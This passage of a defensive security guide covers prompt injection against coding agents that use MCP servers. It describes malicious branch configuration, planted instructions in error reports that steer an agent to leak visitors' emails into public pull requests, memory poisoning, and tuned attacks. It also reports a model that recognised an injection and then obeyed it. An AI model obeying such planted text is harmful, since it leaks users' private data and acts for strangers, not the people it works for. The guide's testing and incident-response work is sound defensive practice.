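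Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". In its view, trusting a folder covers the project's configuration and anything later checked out there, including other branches. It compared this with VS Code's Workspace Trust, and said that the trust prompt is not meant to prevent malicious changes to an already trusted repository.

The comparison is partly fair, because a developer who runs a malicious branch's tests faces a similar risk without an agent. But someone who opens Claude Code to review a branch hasn't necessarily decided to run anything from it. Vendors also haven't treated the problem consistently. felixbillieres notes that the same kind of flaw in Cursor received a CVE, and Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found lasting approvals in Codex and Gemini CLI as well as Claude Code.

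Before checking out the outsider's date-format branch, the web team can look for changes to this configuration:

```sh
git diff --name-only main...date-fix -- .mcp.json .claude
```

If the command lists any files, a developer should read them outside the agent or open the branch in a container that holds no passwords. Resetting earlier approvals with `claude mcp reset-project-choices` isn't enough for an unfamiliar branch. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a repository whose own settings approved its server once the developer trusted the folder. In automated runs, the trust prompt doesn't appear, so the same attack works without a click.

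#### Servers that anyone can call

If a server on the internet has no login, an attacker can call its tools directly, and the agent's sandbox and approval prompts won't stop those calls.

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched for such servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and tested 414. Of those tested, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth. Some of these require an API key or another token instead, so the number with no protection is much smaller. The one scan that counted servers with tools anyone could call found 106 out of 464 (23%). Padilla says testing covered only servers reachable without authentication, so the 91.8% probably overstates how rare OAuth is among all internet-facing servers.

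The survey found 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without requiring a login. Padilla identified them largely from their names and descriptions, and one server can have many of them. The survey didn't cover servers that run on users' own machines, and nobody has independently repeated it. But Padilla manually confirmed 68 vulnerabilities, which is ample reason for the web team to try calling its own error tracker's server from outside without a token.

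### The web team before and after three changes

The web team's agent currently has all three of Meta's properties, as well as a command line with the developer's permissions. The team makes three changes:

1. It replaces the agent's token with one for the public repository only, from an account that can't merge changes.
2. It moves the agent's commands and file functions into a container with a copy of that repository and no passwords or keys.
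3. It removes the container's network access, after installing the packages the project needs. The code-hosting server stays outside the container and opens pull requests.

| Could a steered agent... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| read the private repository? | Yes | No |
| read the developer's passwords and keys? | Yes | No |
| delete the developer's files? | Yes | Only the copy in the container |
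| download and run a stranger's package? | Yes | No |
| send data to a server of the attacker's choice? | Yes | No |
| copy other visitors' details into a public pull request? | Yes | Yes |
| propose harmful code? | Yes | Yes |
| give the developer false advice? | Yes | Yes |

Error reports can contain visitors' names and email addresses, so the agent may have private data even without the private repository. The tracker's server should remove these details before returning a report. Until it does, Meta's rule requires supervision, so a developer should read each pull request before the agent publishes it.

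The agent can no longer fix a bug that involves private code, add a new package, consult online documentation or run tests that call an outside service. Suppose 4 of the 35 error reports and issues each day need a file from the private repository. A developer could write a short task for each and start a separate session that can read the file but doesn't contain the stranger's text. At five minutes each, this would take 20 minutes a day, or about 83 hours over the working year.

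The team also has to check what happens after the agent opens a pull request, because many projects then run their tests automatically on another machine. On GitHub, tests for a branch in the team's own repository can access the repository's secrets, while tests for an outsider's copy normally can't. A steered agent could change the tests to read those secrets and send them out, even if the agent itself stays inside its container. The team should keep secrets out of any test run that starts before a person has reviewed the agent's code.

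## Testing the set-up and responding when an agent has been steered

Even with a narrow token, a container and no network access, the web team's agent can follow some instructions planted by a stranger, such as copying visitors' details into a public pull request. How often it would do so depends on the model, the host and the wording of the planted text, so the team has to measure this on its own set-up.

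### Planting harmless instructions

An instruction planted in the live tracker could steer a colleague's agent, so the team should test on a copy of the tracker and a spare repository. The instruction should be harmless but leave a trace. Two would suit the web team:

- Add a made-up word, such as `kestrel-31`, to the pull request's description. The agent has to write these descriptions to do its job, so none of the team's limits would prevent this.
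- Request a page from a test server that nobody else has a reason to contact. Security researchers call this a canary server, because any request it receives is a warning.

As in the tracing test, each planted copy needs its own marker. The test then goes like this:

1. Pick fields from the writer list that outsiders can fill, such as an error report's title, error message and visitor's comment.
2. Ask the agent directly, as its user, to do what the planted text will ask. If it can't, look for a trace of the attempt in the command log. Without any trace, the test can't detect obedience.
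3. Run an ordinary task without planted text, such as fixing the day's errors. This shows how often the agent normally completes the task and how often alerts go off for no reason.
4. Plant the instruction and run the same task in a new session with no saved memory. The developer's request shouldn't mention the planted text.
5. Change one thing at a time: the route, the field, the wording or the model.
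6. Repeat every combination, and write down the versions of the host, the model and the servers.

A low attack success rate can mislead without the direct request and the run without planted text, because an agent that can't do anything would also score 0%. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 12 frameworks, most of them libraries that developers use to build agents. AG2 had an attack success rate of only 4.6%, mainly because its software rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model tried to make. Pydantic AI rejected tools with duplicate names, so 250 runs counted as resistant before the model had read anything. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often the agents completed their tasks without planted text.

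Other researchers have built such comparisons into their tests. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, SkillSentry compares matching runs with and without the skill it is testing. AgentS4D runs the same 328 cases on four agent programs and five models. The cases have risky content in user requests, documents, web pages, tools, skills or saved memory.

The web team's three fields, two routes, five wordings and two models make 60 combinations. Testing each one five times takes 300 runs. The same fields, routes and models without planted text add 12 combinations, or another 60 runs.

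The wordings should differ a lot. One might be a plain request, another might imitate the tracker's own advice, as Tenet's fake report did, and at least one should be in another language. Shaikh and Montaruli's planted text in Chinese or German, which presented the action as a compliance step, worked in 66.0% of runs, compared with 27.2% for their main group of poisoned tool descriptions.

### Counting obedience, tasks and alerts

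Suppose the web team's runs produce these results:

| Result | With planted text (300 runs) | Without (60 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to do what the text asked | 12 (4%) | 0 |
| The action took effect | 3 (1%) | 0 |
| The agent completed its task | 246 (82%) | 54 (90%) |
| An alert went off | 30 (10%) | 3 (5%) |

The model obeyed in 12 runs (4%), but the team's limits stopped 9 of those attempts, so only 3 (1% of runs) succeeded. If the team reported only the 1%, nobody would realise how much depends on the limits, and someone might later reopen the container's network access without repeating the test.

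The alerts also need to be checked against the runs in which the agent obeyed. If they went off in only 5 of those 12 runs, the team would have missed the other 7. A model can also recognize an attack and still obey it. Shaikh and Montaruli found that in 4 of the 10 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 fell for an attack, it first identified the text as a prompt injection and then followed its instructions.

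Shaikh and Montaruli also graded their evidence that the agent had followed the attacker's instructions. Of 2,113 successful attacks, 64.9% showed only that the agent had made a harmful call, such as one containing the attacker's address. Another 23.0% reached the canary server, and 12.1% delivered a secret that the researchers had planted. Many calls in the first group went to a fake tool that only recorded them, so they could have caused real harm outside the test.

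Test results should list runs that ended in an error in a separate row. Claude Fable 5's attack success rate of 0.4% excludes such runs, most of which were refusals by the provider's filter. Counting them all as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%. The 0.4% figure is fairer because refusals aren't successful attacks, but a team that gets many errors should find out why before quoting a low rate.

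Repeating the runs matters most for individual fields. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole test twice, the overall rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, but 635 of the 9,720 combinations (6.5%) gave a different result the second time.

### How much a clean result proves

If none of 50 runs succeeds, the true rate could still be well above zero. A one-sided 95% bound is the rate p at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

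(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058, or about 5.8%

The team needs 299 runs without a success to bring this bound down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%. If the web team pooled both models, its 300 runs would be just enough for 1%. For each model separately, 150 runs without a success give a bound of 2.0%.

Even a much lower success rate adds up over repeated attempts, as with the 100 fake error reports. If each hostile record has a 0.5% chance of steering the agent, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is again about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

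An agent with this 0.5% rate would get through 50 test runs with no successful attacks about 78% of the time. A team could therefore see a clean result and deploy an agent that an attacker who kept trying would probably steer.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends 200 copies of the same text, a model that refuses the first may refuse all of them, so the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than 63%. If the attacker rewrites the text after each failure, the chance may be higher. Independence also matters for the test, because 50 runs with the same wording give little evidence about how the model responds to other wordings.

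### Studies that planted text in tool descriptions

Published measurements can help a team choose what to test, but many of them concern tool descriptions, which outsiders can't write to. Those results help a team judge the danger from a malicious server, but they apply only indirectly to resources.

#### Seven clients

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard compared seven clients (host applications) in November 2025 and published the results in March 2026 as *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* For each attack, they connected a malicious server, made an ordinary request such as adding two numbers, and graded the result. "Partial" means the attack ran with warnings or limitations.

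| Client | Read secret files | Log the user's activity | Create a disguised link | Run a downloaded script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
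| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

No client was safe against all four attacks, but some of the grades are poor measures of resistance. Huang and colleagues rated Claude Code and Gemini CLI safe from disguised links on the grounds that a terminal can't produce them, whatever the model does. Cursor and Cline ran downloaded scripts when explicitly told to, but rejected addresses with obviously suspicious names. A team that gave its canary server a name like that would overestimate its agent's resistance.

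The client's effect is also hard to separate from the model's. Claude Desktop and Claude Code both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet they got different grades for reading files. The difference may come from the programs around the model or from chance, since each combination has a single grade rather than a success rate. All the versions are about a year old (Cursor's was 1.6.45), so the table is a poor guide to which client to choose now.

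#### Twelve frameworks and 18 models

In a study they presented in November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli connected the agent to both an ordinary server and a malicious one. From 22 to 24 July, they tested combinations of 12 frameworks (counting OpenAI's plain programming interface as one), 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a result.

The model made the biggest difference. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the frameworks were between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. But the framework could still matter for a particular model. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine frameworks, so a team should test the combination of model and framework it plans to use.

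Of the 45 scenarios, 26 used tool descriptions. At least one scenario planted text in a resource and at least one planted it in a tool result, but the results don't give a separate rate for either. The "notification injection" scenario put a claim about notifications into a tool description and never sent planted text through a notification, so its 10.0% rate doesn't apply to resource updates.

### A study of returned data

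*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, from September 2026, is much more relevant to resources because it covers data that legitimate servers return. Its program, MCPSEC, looks for tools that could pass a stranger's text to the model. MCPSEC uses only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, so it doesn't need the server's code or a login.

The researchers examined 177 tools from 20 popular servers, including those for GitHub, Sentry and Supabase. They planted text in controlled tests and confirmed that 95 were vulnerable. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of these, while a general-purpose agent given the same descriptions found 81. The search cost an average of $1.65 per server.

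"Vulnerable" here means that a stranger's text can reach the model in a form that could work as an instruction. It doesn't mean that an agent obeyed, so 95 out of 177 isn't an attack success rate. MCPSEC flagged 143 tools, but the results don't give a false alarm rate because the researchers couldn't safely test some of the tools they left unconfirmed.

When the researchers ran the 143 flagged tools with harmless requests, 104 (72.7%) returned outside text that could carry an instruction, either word for word or reformatted. Only 6 had an effective safeguard, such as a filter or a deliberately short reply, and 132 (92.3%) had none. After reading the code, the reviewers judged the predicted attack implausible for all 6. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that server developers could do much more.

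The general-purpose agent's mistakes suggest which fields to test. Of the 14 vulnerable tools it missed, 12 belonged to collaboration services such as GitHub and Slack. It treated merging a pull request or looking up a profile as a trusted operation, although the reply can contain a title or biography that someone else wrote. The web team should therefore check what its tools return after an action as well as after a read request.

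### Figures in system cards

Developers report their own injection tests in the system cards they publish for new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external test by the security company Gray Swan. Mythos 5's coding score was between those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview.

The coding figures below come from Digital Applied (2026), which quotes that card. The browser figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the April card for Mythos Preview. The GPT-6 Sol result, which OpenAI reported on 7 October, comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

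| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, with attacks adapted to the model | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 2.09% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser, without and with extra safeguards | 0.68% and 0.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 80.41% and 7.43% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

OpenAI also reported 99.99% robustness to direct injection for GPT-6 Sol, but 97.13% for indirect injection, which is the relevant figure for an agent that reads tickets.

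Mythos Preview was far more resistant than Opus 4.6. Its attack success rate in the browser test was 0.00%, but with only 148 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.0%.

A team comparing two cards should also check how many attempts each percentage covers. The coding test included 200 attempts at each scenario. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeeded, someone with 200 independent tries would have about a 56% chance of steering the agent at least once. If it's the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the agent is much harder to steer.

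In December 2026, Gray Swan launched an independent tracker that gives attackers up to 15 attempts. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The choice of model matters, but none of these tests used the web team's host, tools or records.

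The figures also go out of date quickly. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the September models resisted indirect injection better than their predecessors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 9 November as the release date of the next versions, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a section on prompt injection in the system card for those versions.

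### Attacks tuned to a defence

A published score covers only the attacks the testers tried, but an attacker can try many wordings in private and send the one that works.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), its latest models did so well on the usual tests that OpenAI could no longer learn much from them, so it trained another model to find stronger attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli cite AdapTools, a program that adapts its wording and choice of tools to the target and succeeded 2.13 times as often as fixed attacks. At that ratio, a published success rate of 2% for fixed attacks would become about 4.3%.

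None of the 720 attempts succeeded in a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode, but *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a researcher's targeted attack later worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that the test's zero success rate didn't extend to the attacks a determined person would try.

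Companies that sell protection have a reason to stress such failures. In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claimed to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. A month later, Gray Swan also reported successful attacks on the model, at a rate of 2.5%.

After the first round, someone who knows the web team's defences should spend a day trying to beat them. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions, iAfrica reports. An error report with a long stack trace is an obvious place to hide one. The team should report the success rate of attacks tuned to its defences separately. It should also hold back a few attack wordings to test after it has made its fixes, because those fixes may block only the wordings it has already tried.

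### When an agent has been steered

The first sign that an agent has been steered may be a strange command, a pull request with unrelated content or a visit to the canary server. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend keeping canaries in place during normal work. The web team could also leave a fake access key in the container, since nobody has a good reason to use it.

Huang and colleagues advise organisations to prepare an incident response plan in advance. For a steered agent, it could have these steps:

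1. Stop the session and its background jobs, and suspend the agent's tokens. If the log shows that a key has leaked, revoke that key immediately. Don't ask the agent to explain or undo what it did, because the planted text is still in its context.
2. Preserve the evidence before anyone deletes anything. Save the raw record with its hash and edit history, the protocol log, the text that the host sent to the model, and the agent's commands. Disconnect the container but keep it.
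3. Find out what else read the record. Search the logs for its address and for a distinctive phrase, since a copy may have a different address. Include colleagues' sessions, scheduled agents and AI-written summaries, and block agents from reading the record in the meantime.
4. Clear cached copies and saved memory. A model may have stored the instruction in its own words, so searching the memory for the original phrase isn't enough. Restore a version from before the agent first read the record, or delete the memory.
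5. Check for changes to configuration, instruction files and skills, and to scripts that run automatically. Look at everything the agent has merged or proposed since the first reading.
6. Replace every credential that the affected sessions could read, not only those that the log shows leaving. Use a clean machine, because a planted command could steal the new keys too. Then check each service's access log for use of the old ones.
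7. Turn the case into a test, with a harmless action in place of the attacker's.

The second step depends on logs that may not exist. Of the seven clients that Huang and colleagues tested, only Cline kept full logs that users could open. Claude Desktop and Continue kept partial ones, and Cursor and Langflow kept none. The extent of logging in Claude Code and Gemini CLI was unclear. A team whose host doesn't keep a full log needs to record the protocol messages before anything goes wrong.

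Saved memory needs its own step because planted text can remain there after a session ends. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, which used a malicious server to supply the text, attacks on memory succeeded in 11.5% of runs, and attacks meant to carry an instruction into a later phase succeeded in 18.2%. The rates may be quite different for text planted in a visitor's comment.

To check the files, the team can compare the suspect folder with a fresh copy of the same approved version:

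```sh
diff -rq clean-copy suspect-copy
```

This lists files that differ between the two folders or exist in only one, including Git's own settings and hooks. It is safer than running `git status` in the suspect folder, because Git can run a program named in that folder's settings. Some differences inside the `.git` folder are normal.

The team should also report the attack to the makers of the host and the server, but it may have to fix the problem itself. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about poisoned tool descriptions and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. These reports concerned malicious servers, so a report about text that a stranger placed on a legitimate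 server might get a better response, though Sentry also declined to fix the root cause in Tenet's case.

#### A leak at the web team

Suppose a developer finds three visitors' email addresses in one of the agent's public pull requests. The team stops the agent, saves the evidence and closes the pull request. Closing it doesn't make the addresses private again, so the team removes them from the page and tells the three visitors.

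The team sees in the log that the agent read error report 4812 in a tool result seven minutes before it opened the pull request. In that report's comment, the visitor asked for other visitors' contact details. The team searches for a phrase from the comment and finds the same text in two earlier reports, along with two more sessions in which the agent read them. The agent did nothing unusual in one of those sessions, but in the other it saved a note that future fixes should "include reporter contacts". The note doesn't contain the phrase the team searched for, so they find it by reading everything the agent saved in that session, and then delete it.

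The container had no network access and held no keys, and the automated tests had no access to secrets, so the team doesn't have to replace a long list of credentials. The team resumes work with a new token for the code-hosting server and changes the tracker's server to remove email addresses from reports before returning them.

For the new test, the team puts a made-up address in one report and a comment with the attacker's wording in another. It runs the old version of the server first, to confirm that the address can end up in a pull request in the spare repository. Then it runs the new version 299 times. If the address never appears, the team can estimate that the attack's true success rate with that wording is below about 1%. The team repeats the test whenever the model, the host or the tracker's server changes.
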